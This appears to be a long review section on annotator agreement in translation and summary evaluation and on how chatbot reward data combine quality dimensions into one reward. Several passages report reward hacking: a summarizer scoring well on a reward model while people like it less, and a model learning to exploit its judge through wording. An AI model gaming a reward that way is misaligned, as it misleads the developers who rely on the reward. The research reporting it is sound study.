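Chatbot developers who want to know which quality decided an annotator's choice can't drop the categories, because the category is the answer. They could still ask annotators to highlight faults before choosing a response, then have someone else sort those faults into dimensions. This would show which faults the annotator noticed, but not which one decided the choice.

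### Choosing the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling replaces ratings with a forced choice. Tang and colleagues showed crowd workers four summaries of a news article and asked which was the most factually consistent and which was the least. Other workers rated the same summaries on five-point or ten-point scales. In another variant, workers picked the best and worst and also rated the size of the gap between them on a three-point scale.

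The study used 100 articles from each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail write summaries of a few sentences with relatively few factual errors, while those trained on XSum compress an article into one sentence and invent more information.

| Method | Alpha, CNN and Daily Mail | Alpha, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.30 |
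| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Best and worst, with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The forced choice helped most where the summaries were similar. Workers had given many of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries a 4 or 5, and Tang and colleagues think having to choose made the workers look for differences. On XSum the summaries varied more, so ratings worked almost as well, and the ten-point scale did better than the plain choice of best and worst.

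Some of the improvement may come from the format itself. Lopsided labels can lower both alpha and kappa. Best-worst scaling always produces one best summary, one worst and two in between, so its labels can't bunch up as the ratings did. As with any ranking, workers also don't have to decide whether a summary is accurate enough, and a worker who finds all four accurate still has to call one the least consistent.

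Tang and colleagues also split the annotators into two groups and compared the systems' average scores between them. On CNN and Daily Mail, the correlation between the groups rose from 0.46 with five-point ratings to 0.88 with best-worst scaling, but on XSum it fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.90. With only four systems, a single change in rank can shift these correlations substantially.

The method cost no more than ratings, since workers received the same pay for the same number of summaries. With two chatbot responses, picking the best and worst is the same as giving a preference label. The method becomes useful with four responses to one prompt, because two choices rank five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Developers can also ask about one dimension at a time, as Tang and colleagues did, and ask how large the difference is, even with only two responses.

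### Marking two translations together

In ordinary MQM, an annotator sees one translation at a time and may mark an error in one system's output but miss the same error in another's. If two translations of the bridge sentence both say "Thursday" and the annotator marks the error in only one, the formula scores them five points apart even though both contain the same error.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, showed professional translators two translations at once and had them mark the errors in both. In a third version of the task, the translators marked no errors and only rated one translation as better or much better than the other, or the two as about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three versions. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made the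 comparisons difficult.

| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha on which is better, Chinese into English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha on which is better, English into German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese into English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English into German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Shared errors marked identically, Chinese into English | 24% | 67% | – |
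| Shared errors marked identically, English into German | 40% | 78% | – |

The last two rows show how often an annotator gave the same error the same span, category and severity in both translations. The improvement is large, but it may not all be due to the layout. Consistency also rose for pairs of translations that the annotators hadn't seen together, to 45% for Chinese and 61% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators carried over what they had learned from direct comparisons. Greater experience could have had the same effect, because the ordinary MQM marks were from the year before, when the translators were working on a different project.

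Each annotator worked alone, so anchoring on other people's marks can't explain the higher alphas. But the increases are modest, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in agreement among these experts was not significant. To check whether a translation's score depended on the translation shown beside it, they had one German system annotated twice, paired with a different system each time, and its scores hardly changed.

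Seeing an alternative did affect what annotators found. For Chinese, they marked more major accuracy errors than before, many of which they had previously overlooked, judging by a sample of 50 segments. They also reclassified some errors from terminology or style to accuracy. What an annotator says is wrong with a text can therefore depend on what they compare it with, which matters for any question about why one response is better.

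This procedure clarifies the judgment more directly than the others and is the easiest to transfer to chatbots, since people who compare chatbot responses already see them together. The cheaper version, without marking, is almost identical to how developers collect preference labels. Song and colleagues estimate that this version costs about a third less than MQM, but even with professional translators, it had an alpha of only 0.24 in both languages.

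Annotators making the plain choice agreed less on longer segments. For German, alpha fell from 0.31 on the shortest third of segments, which averaged 11 words, to 0.16 on the longest third, which averaged 129. With marking, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.28. Many chatbot responses are longer than 129 words, so marking faults before choosing may be worth the extra time. The benefit could be smaller than in translation, though, because two translations of one sentence share much of their wording and many of their errors, whereas two chatbots may answer a question in completely different ways.

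### Giving annotators a second look

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators a finished set of MQM marks to correct. The marks came from the same translator, from another translator or from an automatic system, and the translators weren't told which. For Chinese into English, they made these changes, as percentages of the original number of marks:

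| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| Another translator | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Automatic system | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |

The results for German were similar. Even when translators reviewed their own work, they added 30% more marks in Chinese and 41% more in German. Much of the disagreement over whether a sentence contains an error may therefore come from people overlooking errors they would otherwise have marked.

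Reviewers may simply accept the marks they are given. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document in each language, labelling a random word or two as a major error where no annotator had seen one. Reviewers left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese and 25% for German. A few reviewers account for much of this. The median reviewer kept 9% for Chinese and 14% for German, but one German reviewer kept 79%. Random marks are easier to reject than an annotator's plausible mistake, so these figures may understate the problem.

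The researchers measured agreement between groups of annotators who had not seen each other's marks. Suppose Anna reviews her own marks while Ben reviews Clara's. Anna has seen nothing from Ben or Clara, and they have seen nothing from her, so copying can't explain any increase in agreement between her final version and Ben's. Between such groups, F1 for the marked characters rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese and from 0.32 to 0.39 for German. The share of comparisons on which both sides agreed about which translation was better, or that the two were equal, rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese and from 57% to 66% for German.

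This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in agreement between people who have seen the same marks. F1 may overstate the gain slightly, because reviewers who highlight more text will overlap more often by chance. The procedure also requires a second pass by a professional.

Annotators could review their comparisons of chatbot responses in the same way, and would probably notice false statements they had missed. Reviewing the stated reason for a choice is riskier, because people who see the reason they gave last week may just confirm it. Developers who want to know whether the reason is stable should hide the earlier answer.

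### Starting from a model's marks

Annotation is cheaper when a model does the first pass. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 highlighted possible errors, then professional translators corrected the highlights and gave each translation their own ESA score. The setup favoured marking too much, because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding a missed error.

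With assistance, the correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. For scores calculated from the highlights, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to the shared starting point. They treat the first increase as a gain in quality because only people chose those scores. This isn't convincing, because two annotators who see the same highlights are given the same reasons to lower a score, which could raise agreement even if the highlights were wrong. The average score did fall with assistance, from 81.8 to 76.7.

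The study checked in several ways whether annotators trusted the model blindly. Annotators made about as many corrections at the end of the task as at the beginning. When the researchers inserted random words that the model hadn't highlighted, annotators marked them in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for people working without assistance. However, they scored the damaged version lower only 76% of the time, compared with 86% without assistance. Random words are also easy to spot, so this doesn't show that annotators would catch a plausible mistranslation the model had missed.

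When the model highlighted nothing in a segment, annotators added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the model misses few errors, but the annotators may instead have trusted the model when it highlighted nothing. WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.4 errors per segment on average in the same material, while the model marked 1.5. In Riley and colleagues' study, too, translators who started from automatic marks added marks for far more errors than the systems had found.

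Some evidence suggests that the gain is real. Assisted scores correlated at 0.29 with WMT's own MQM scores, whose annotators had never seen the highlights, compared with 0.24 for unassisted ESA. Riley and colleagues likewise found that automatic marks usually brought translators closer to the reviewed human annotations. Annotation time fell only slightly, from 58 to 52 seconds per segment with ESA, and by 12% for Chinese and 2% for German with MQM.

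The greatest concern for reward annotation is bias towards the model that supplies the highlights. GPT-4's translations ranked first according to both the model's marks and the assisted annotators, and Zouhar and colleagues consider their method biased towards systems built on the highlighting model. They suggest taking highlights from two models. If a chatbot's developer uses the same chatbot to highlight faults in its responses, annotators may learn to overlook the faults it misses. Having a model suggest which quality should decide the choice would be worse, because annotators could agree with one click and researchers could not check the answer against errors in the text. Planting false suggestions, as Riley and colleagues did, would at least show how often people accept them.

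### Discussing disagreements

Two studies of product-review summaries report that alpha rose after raters discussed their disagreements. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024), three master's students rated 13 summaries for each of 32 products on seven dimensions, from 1 to 5. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025) used the same dimensions for 14 summaries of each of 50 products, and these summaries also drew on product descriptions and specifications. All the raters had experience with this kind of summary.

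| Alpha | Siledar, first round | Siledar, after discussion | Attri, first round | Attri, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
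| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

In both studies, when two raters differed by two points or more, the raters discussed the summary until all three ratings were within one point of each other. Much of the increase in agreement was inevitable because the rule required raters to converge. SummEval's second round also had raters revisit large differences, but it did not require them to converge.

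A short calculation shows how much. If three whole-number ratings lie within a point of each other, they are either identical or split two to one, as in 4, 4 and 5. The squared differences between pairs are then 0, 1 and 1, so their average can't exceed 2/3. The squared difference expected by chance is about twice the variance of all the ratings. If alpha uses squared differences, then:

lowest possible alpha ≈ 1 − 1 / (3 × variance)

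If the ratings have a variance of 1, the rule guarantees an alpha of about 0.67, Krippendorff's lower threshold, even if one rater gives way every time. The guaranteed alpha rises with the variance.

The first-round figures estimate how well people agree when working separately, and also show which dimensions are easier. The dimensions rank in the same order in both studies, except that the top two swap places. Siledar and colleagues explain that raters could check faithfulness and aspect coverage against the reviews.

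Attri and colleagues credit detailed guidelines with improving agreement on relevance, because the guidelines standardised what counted as important. But alpha for relevance rose by 0.16, the same as the average increase, so the figures don't show that the guidelines had a special effect. To separate the effect of the guidelines from that of discussion, the raters would have had to apply the revised guidelines to new summaries without discussion. Stymne and Ahrenberg did this with translation errors, and agreement on detailed labels still rose substantially.

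Discussion among annotators can correct oversights and show where the instructions need a rule, and this is equally true for chatbot responses. But agreement should be measured on answers given before any discussion. If annotators discussed each pair until they named the same deciding dimension, alpha would always be 1, even if one insistent annotator had chosen every answer. Developers can keep the original answers, use the discussions to improve the instructions, and then measure agreement on new pairs.

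### Training

Training doesn't show annotators other people's answers to the item they are judging, so their labels can remain independent. In a master's thesis, *Establishing the Viability of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics Framework*, Snow (2015) concludes that MQM is valid and practical for the translation industry, but that it is unclear whether people can use it reliably without extensive training.

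In *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* (Mariana, Cox and Melby, 2015), nine English speakers with advanced French but no translation training learned MQM in less than an hour. They then marked errors in 29 student translations of a short French news story, usually with two raters per translation. Marking each translation took about 12 minutes.

Most of the novices were fairly consistent in using the scheme, but some were much stricter than others. Their average scores ranged from 4 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. A statistical analysis that accounted for their having rated different translations still found clear differences in strictness. Because the sets of translations they rated overlapped, the analysis could also estimate each rater's strictness and the score an average rater would have given.

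All the raters and two certified translators also scored one common translation. The novices averaged 61.6% and the translators 62.6%, which Mariana and colleagues take as evidence that novices can use MQM validly. A single translation is weak evidence, particularly since the novices' scores varied widely. The certified translators gave similar scores, 66.9% and 58.3%, but didn't always find the same types of error.

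The correction for strictness adds little when annotators compare two chatbot responses, because a strict annotator is strict with both. It also doesn't help to decide who is right when two annotators choose the same response but one cites its accuracy and the other its style.

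## How chatbot reward data collect and combine quality dimensions

OpenAI tested reward training on summaries before using it for chatbots. That study rated the summaries on separate quality dimensions, so it directly links summarization ratings to chatbot reward annotation.

### Preferences and ratings in one study

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of posts on the website Reddit. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and then trained a summarizer to maximise:

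reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the summary under the new model / its probability under the original model)

The constant β sets the strength of a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the summarizer produces summaries that score well but that people dislike. As the researchers weakened it, annotators at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

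This formula contains no separate quality scores. The dimensions influenced the reward only through the annotators' instructions, which listed six qualities, most important first: representing the post well, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, concision and style. The instructions stated that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another and that annotators would learn how to do this through practice and feedback, so the weights were never written down.

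To evaluate the finished summarizers, annotators rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. Coverage is close to SummEval's relevance and accuracy to its consistency, while coherence also includes grammar. The accuracy scale accounts for severity, since any unsupported statement limits the score to 5 and a substantial one lowers it to 4. Reward training improved all four ratings, especially coverage. Summarizers with higher coverage also had higher overall ratings, but this correlation between systems doesn't show what determined individual choices.

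One comparison shows how hard those choices could be. The writer of a post is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. She never quite expresses the first doubt, so the summary is inaccurate, but it covers more of the post. Summary B says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses the main point. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. They may all have noticed the same faults and weighed them differently.

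In Stiennon and colleagues' training comparisons, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, this is a kappa of 0.44. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Removing the less confident labels made the reward model worse, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement didn't help. A reward model can evidently learn from noisy labels if there are enough of them, but this gives little assurance that the label on any single pair is right.

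Developers soon had language models annotate on the same four dimensions. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) includes a prompt with a worked example, in which one summary gets 7 for coherence, 9 for accuracy, 6 for coverage and 7 overall, and another gets 3, 4, 8 and 4. The example therefore also shows the model how to trade one dimension off against another. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) still defines the four dimensions in nearly the same words as the 2020 instructions.

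### What chatbot datasets ask for

NVIDIA has released the best-documented series of chatbot ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,120 responses rated on five dimensions. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the dimensions but used several annotators per response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,476 comparisons with short written reasons. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 for its ratings. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company collected human judgments while training a large open-weight model.

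| Data | Dimensions | Scale | Annotators | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 for each | About 200 people, one per response | None possible with one rating each |
| HelpSteer2 | The same five | 0 to 4 for each | About 1,000 people, at least three per response | Weighted kappa 0.43 to 0.79, after filtering |
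| HelpSteer3-Preference | One preference, with the same five in the guidelines | Slightly better, better or much better, in either direction | Over 6,400 people, three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1 to 5 for each | GPT-4 | Not comparable, since one model gave the ratings |
| Beam | Safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity, tone | Five points for each, plus a preference | Five people per pair | A model judge cleared the level of agreement between people |

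The dimensions differ in kind as well as number. Complexity and verbosity describe a response but don't measure its quality, since a specialist may want a complex answer and a child a simple one. Beam's "focus" and "coverage" are judgments of quality, so a higher rating is always better. Developers can therefore add Beam's ratings together more easily, but annotators have to know what the user wants before giving them.

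HelpSteer2 reports agreement at three stages. The coefficient is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises disagreements by their squared size.

| | First ratings | After improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

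The improvements included clearer rules, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. But the team also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five. Finally, it dropped every pair of responses for which annotators' helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. It isn't possible to tell from the table how much of the gain came from clearer rules, and the first column is the best guide to what a new project should expect.

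Coherence had the lowest agreement at first, probably in part because nearly all the responses were coherent. They averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, and kappa is low when most items get the same label.

HelpSteer3-Preference also kept the three closest judgments for each pair and excluded pairs where these differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, so its agreement coefficient of 0.89 needs a similar correction. Like the discussion rule in the product-review studies, this filter guarantees some agreement by itself. The average squared difference between the three judgments can't exceed 8/3, and the published spread of the preferences implies about 7.6 by chance. The coefficient therefore can't fall below about 1 − 2.67/7.6 = 0.65.

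The filter may also remove the most informative pairs. Wang and colleagues treat large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something important. But annotators can also disagree because they weigh the same observations differently, as the seven judges of the wedding summaries may have done. A reward model trained only on the remaining pairs gets fewer examples of these conflicts.

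### One quality under several names

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. By the formula used earlier for SummEval, a kappa of 0.79 gives the average of three ratings a reliability of about 0.92. If annotators' errors in the two ratings were unrelated, the correlation couldn't be higher than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. Some errors must therefore affect both ratings, as when an annotator wrongly thinks a fact is false and lowers both.

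The guidelines published with HelpSteer3-Preference make this likely, because they define helpfulness as an overall rating that takes account of the other four dimensions. Adding helpfulness to correctness therefore counts correctness twice.

Reflection AI found something similar with nine dimensions. It ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many ratings, and found a single dominant "quality" factor. This factor correlated at 0.95 with annotators' overall preferences. Reflection AI takes the result as support for the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one score. The result is equally compatible with a halo effect, since the same annotators gave the ratings and the preferences. Under either explanation, the nine ratings provide much less information than nine independent ratings would.

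### Rules for trading one quality against another

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines tell annotators how to resolve conflicts between quality dimensions, which the 2020 instructions for summaries didn't. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness (with following instructions ahead of factual accuracy), then clarity. Length and complexity should normally affect a preference only when the responses are otherwise tied, and small grammatical errors only when the responses look equal. If everything is tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter response.

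Annotators are also told to weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. If a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, a response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets both right but names England. The first response has two errors instead of one, but it correctly answers the user's question. MQM's severity levels follow the same reasoning but assign numerical weights to errors.

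To see which qualities annotators mentioned, Wang and colleagues searched the written reasons for keywords.

| Quality | Reasons with a keyword |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% |

Nearly a third of the annotators' reasons mention verbosity, although the guidelines say length should rarely matter. Some of these annotators may have been following the guidelines, because the keywords used to identify mentions of verbosity include "comprehensive" and "detailed", which can also describe a complete answer. The share of reasons mentioning correctness was higher for science questions, at 62.4%.

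Groups of annotators used the scale differently despite written rules. On general, science and coding prompts, judgments clustered around "better" in either direction, while on multilingual prompts they clustered around a tie. A different company had recruited the multilingual annotators and may have trained them to be more cautious, though Wang and colleagues also suggest that those prompts were easier and the responses more alike. Anyone who uses preference strength as a training signal should check for such differences.

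### Marking errors in conversations

The closest chat equivalent of error marking is ABC-Eval, which Finch, Finch and Choi introduced in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2023). Annotators go through a conversation turn by turn and record whether the chatbot showed specific behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or stating something false. The chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its turns that show it. Finch and colleagues found that annotators generally agreed more on these behaviours than on rating scales, and concluded that the labels were more suitable for measuring separate dimensions. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines go less far, keeping ratings but adding checkboxes for faults such as "contains incorrect information", "key information is missing" and "contains repetitions".

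Neither scheme can adopt MQM's method unchanged, because translation annotators have advantages that chatbot annotators lack. Translation annotators can check every statement against a source text. A chatbot annotator often has to find the evidence, which is why NVIDIA allowed web searches (but not help from language models). Translation annotators also judge only one task, while chatbot prompts range from debugging code to consoling a friend. Stiennon and colleagues had to change their instructions even between two kinds of summary, telling annotators to care less about smooth sentences when the text was a news article.

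The third advantage is an agreed specification, which chatbot prompts seldom provide. HelpSteer2's team had to work out with its contractor how to rate helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear.

### Turning several scores into one

Training usually needs a single number for each response, so someone has to combine the dimensions. A fixed formula is the simplest way, as with MQM's penalties. With ratings, it becomes a weighted sum:

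reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

HelpSteer2's reward model predicts all five ratings, and its designers combined three of them:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Because the model predicts ratings, its scores are meant to be comparable between prompts. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model aren't comparable in this way, since adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

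Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference, a later NVIDIA paper, argues that RewardBench is flawed. For example, the preferred answers to mathematics problems are formatted differently from the rejected ones, and GPT-4 decided some of the labels. Weights fitted to flawed preferences can inherit the flaws.

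This reward gave correctness a large weight, but when the team trained a chatbot with it, the chatbot's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. A general measure of helpfulness rose slightly. The team suspects the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format used in the test.

Developers can also **fit the weights to overall preferences**. If annotators have rated both responses on each dimension and then chosen one, logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the choices:

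probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × difference₁ + w₂ × difference₂ + …))

Each difference is A's score minus B's on one dimension. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each response's overall score built from its dimension scores. Another option is to ask people how much each quality mattered, as in the PRISM dataset.

Fitted weights depend on the responses being compared as well as on annotators' preferences. Reflection AI collected new judgments every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, using the latest versions of its model. Coverage had the largest weight at first, but its weight declined as the model improved, and focus became more important. This can happen even if annotators' preferences stay the same. If nearly every response covers the question, the remaining differences in coverage are small and hard to rate, and they no longer predict which response annotators prefer.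 Similarly, coherence correlates less with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in the first HelpSteer, whose responses were less coherent. A developer who dropped coverage because its weight was low could train a model that stops covering the question.

One set of weights may also be wrong for different requests. ArmoRM, a reward model described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), **lets the weights depend on the prompt**:

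reward = w₁(prompt) × score₁ + w₂(prompt) × score₂ + …

A small network sets the weights based on the prompt, and they are non-negative and add up to 1. The network could give correctness most of the weight for a medical question, and give tone more weight for a condolence message. HelpSteer2 lists ArmoRM at 90.8% on RewardBench, ahead of its own reward model at 88.8%, although ArmoRM was built on an 8-billion-parameter model and the other on a 70-billion-parameter one. The two were also trained on different data, so the flexible weights may not explain the difference. Such weights also make the reward harder to inspect, because a mistake can come from a score or from the weight chosen for that prompt.

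There is only modest direct evidence that separate ratings improve a reward model. When UltraFeedback's designers mixed in other datasets, their reward models gained 3.1% in accuracy with GPT-4's overall scores and 4.2% with its scores on the separate dimensions.

### How noise changes the winner

Unreliable ratings distort fitted weights in a predictable direction. Suppose coherence really matters to people, but annotators' coherence ratings are partly random. The random part spreads the ratings out without affecting anyone's choice, so each point of coherence seems to matter less than it does. With one dimension and random errors, the effect is roughly:

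fitted weight = true weight × reliability of the ratings

*Poolwise* (2026) calculates how well a single HelpSteer2 annotator's rating matches the others'. The figure is 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. If we treat these as reliabilities, averaging three annotators' ratings raises them to about 0.84 and 0.51.

Suppose response A gets 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, and response B gets 3 and 4. Suppose also that people's true weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, taken from HelpSteer2's formula. The table shows what happens if developers estimate those weights from noisy ratings.

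| Ratings used to fit the weights | Correctness weight | Coherence weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly reliable | 0.80 | 0.45 | 4.10 | **4.20** |
| Average of three annotators | 0.67 | 0.23 | **3.14** | 2.93 |
| One annotator | 0.50 | 0.12 | **2.24** | 1.98 |

People would prefer B, but both sets of fitted weights favour A. Correctness gained weight because annotators could rate it more consistently, not because anyone decided it should count more.

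In real data, the dimensions are correlated, which usually makes the problem worse. If correct answers also tend to be coherent, the regression will shift some of coherence's lost weight onto correctness. Developers should therefore report each dimension's reliability beside its weight and assign extra annotators to the less reliable dimensions.

A dimension may also vary mainly between prompts. *Poolwise* reports a correlation of 0.65 between the complexity ratings of two responses to the same HelpSteer2 prompt, compared with 0.06 for coherence and −0.01 for correctness. A question about quantum physics tends to get two complex answers, so complexity does little to distinguish them. Weights for preference labels should therefore come from differences between responses to the same prompt, not from ratings pooled across prompts.

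### Rewarding parts of a response

A single reward at the end of a long response doesn't show the model which part was good or bad. Wu and colleagues addressed this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Annotators marked errors in answers to factual questions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error. One checks short segments for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, one checks each sentence for factual errors, and one checks the whole answer for missing information. The reward at any point in the text is:

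reward = sum over the three models of (weight × score of the segment that ends there)

If the second sentence of a five-sentence answer contains a wrong fact, the penalty applies to that sentence. The researchers found that this worked better than a single preference-based reward. They could also change the chatbot's behaviour by adjusting the reward weights, for example to get longer and more complete answers. Omissions still have no location in the answer, the same problem translation annotators had when they tried to highlight missing words.

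Human marking is expensive, so Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, had a language model mark the spans. In one experiment, GPT-2 had to continue a text in a positive tone. GPT-3.5 highlighted positive and negative passages, whose words earned +1 or −1, and a separate classifier scored the complete text:

reward = score of the complete text + 0.2 × score of the marked words

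When the prompts were negative, 59% of the continuations were positive, compared with 43% for training on the complete text's score alone. The 43% figure comes from earlier work, so the comparison may not be exact. Sentiment is also much easier to locate in a text than a factual error or a confusing explanation.

Translation researchers have gone furthest in using error severities as rewards. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), Ramos and colleagues used xCOMET, which automatically predicts error spans and their severities. They converted each severity into a number and rewarded or penalised the corresponding words. This produced better translations than training with one score per sentence, according to both automatic measures and human evaluators. The result is encouraging for error marking as a training signal, but xCOMET could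 compare each translation with its source text. Most chatbot responses have no source text, so a system would have to recognise errors without one.

### Rubrics and gates

Developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, instead of rating every response on the same general dimensions. The rubric supplies some of the specification that a chat prompt lacks. For example, "covers the request" might become "names three hotels", "gives a price for each" and "recommends one". A judge then answers yes or no to each criterion.

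*RLBFF* (2025), another NVIDIA project, extracts such criteria from people's written feedback. For example, a comment that a program is hard to follow becomes "code readability: no". The reward model learns to predict whether a response satisfies any stated principle, so users can choose the principle when they apply the model. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the mixture of rewarded qualities is already fixed by then.

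Reflection AI trained Beam on writing, planning and summarization prompts with about 22 criteria each. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every required criterion and 0 otherwise. The company found that this all-or-nothing reward produced more responses that fully succeeded than averaging the criteria did, or than combining it with partial credit. Training on these prompts and on tasks whose constraints a program could check raised Beam's score on a separate test of instruction following by 24.7%.

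All-or-nothing scoring works like the rule that one critical error fails a translation. If the score is instead an average over 22 criteria, a response that misses one still earns about 0.95, so fixing the miss adds only about 0.05 to the reward. But all-or-nothing scoring requires every judgment to be reliable. If a judge wrongly rejects each satisfied criterion 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all 22 criteria will pass only 0.98²² ≈ 64% of the time.

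A fixed reward can also determine how a model balances accuracy against giving an answer at all. For factual questions, Beam received 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than declining only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. A reward of 0.8 for declining would raise that threshold to 80%. Of the test questions that Beam declined when reasoning briefly, it answered 41% wrongly when reasoning at length before this training, and 12% afterwards. An earlier reward had five levels that depended on how confident an answer sounded, but the model learned to exploit the judge through its wording.

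For open-ended conversation, Reflection AI returned to an overall comparison. A judge model compared each response with a fixed reference on the nine dimensions and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better. This worked better than scoring responses one at a time, which compressed each prompt's scores into about a quarter of the scale. Developers then had to adjust the reward by hand. They subtracted a length penalty, because the judge rated longer responses higher, and multiplied the reward by two factors, one for padding such as needless follow-up questions and one for withholding an answer. With the first version of the reward, quality rose and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. The final model beat a rival, GLM-5.2, in 56.3% of human comparisons, close to the 56.5% predicted by the company's automatic judge.

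That match shows the automatic judge got the overall result right against one rival. It doesn't show that the judge's reasons were right. When Wang and colleagues, who supplied the example about the French Revolution, compared models' reasons with human ones on HelpSteer3 data, they found that correct choices often came with flawed reasons. This happened for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They therefore rewarded the judge for its reasons as well:

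- −1 if the output had the wrong format
- 0 if the judge chose the wrong response
- 1 if it chose the right response for poor reasons
- 1 + λ if it chose the right response and its main reasons matched the human's

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and another model decides whether the reasons match. Judges trained this way chose the right response more often than judges trained only on the choice. On 49 hand-checked examples, the matching method was about 86% accurate with the model the researchers used. This training treats the human's stated reason as correct, so it can make a judge's explanations more like a human's without making them more faithful to what determined the judge's choice.

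### Testing a reward model on each dimension

A reward model can be accurate overall and still ignore a dimension, so developers need to test dimensions separately. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier on an unchanged reward model's internal representation of a response to predict, for instance, whether annotators rated the response correct. Five of their six tests use labels from the first HelpSteer, and the sixth, for harmlessness, uses another dataset.

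The table compares one reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, with an ordinary chat model of the same family and size. Each test has two possible answers.

| | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% |
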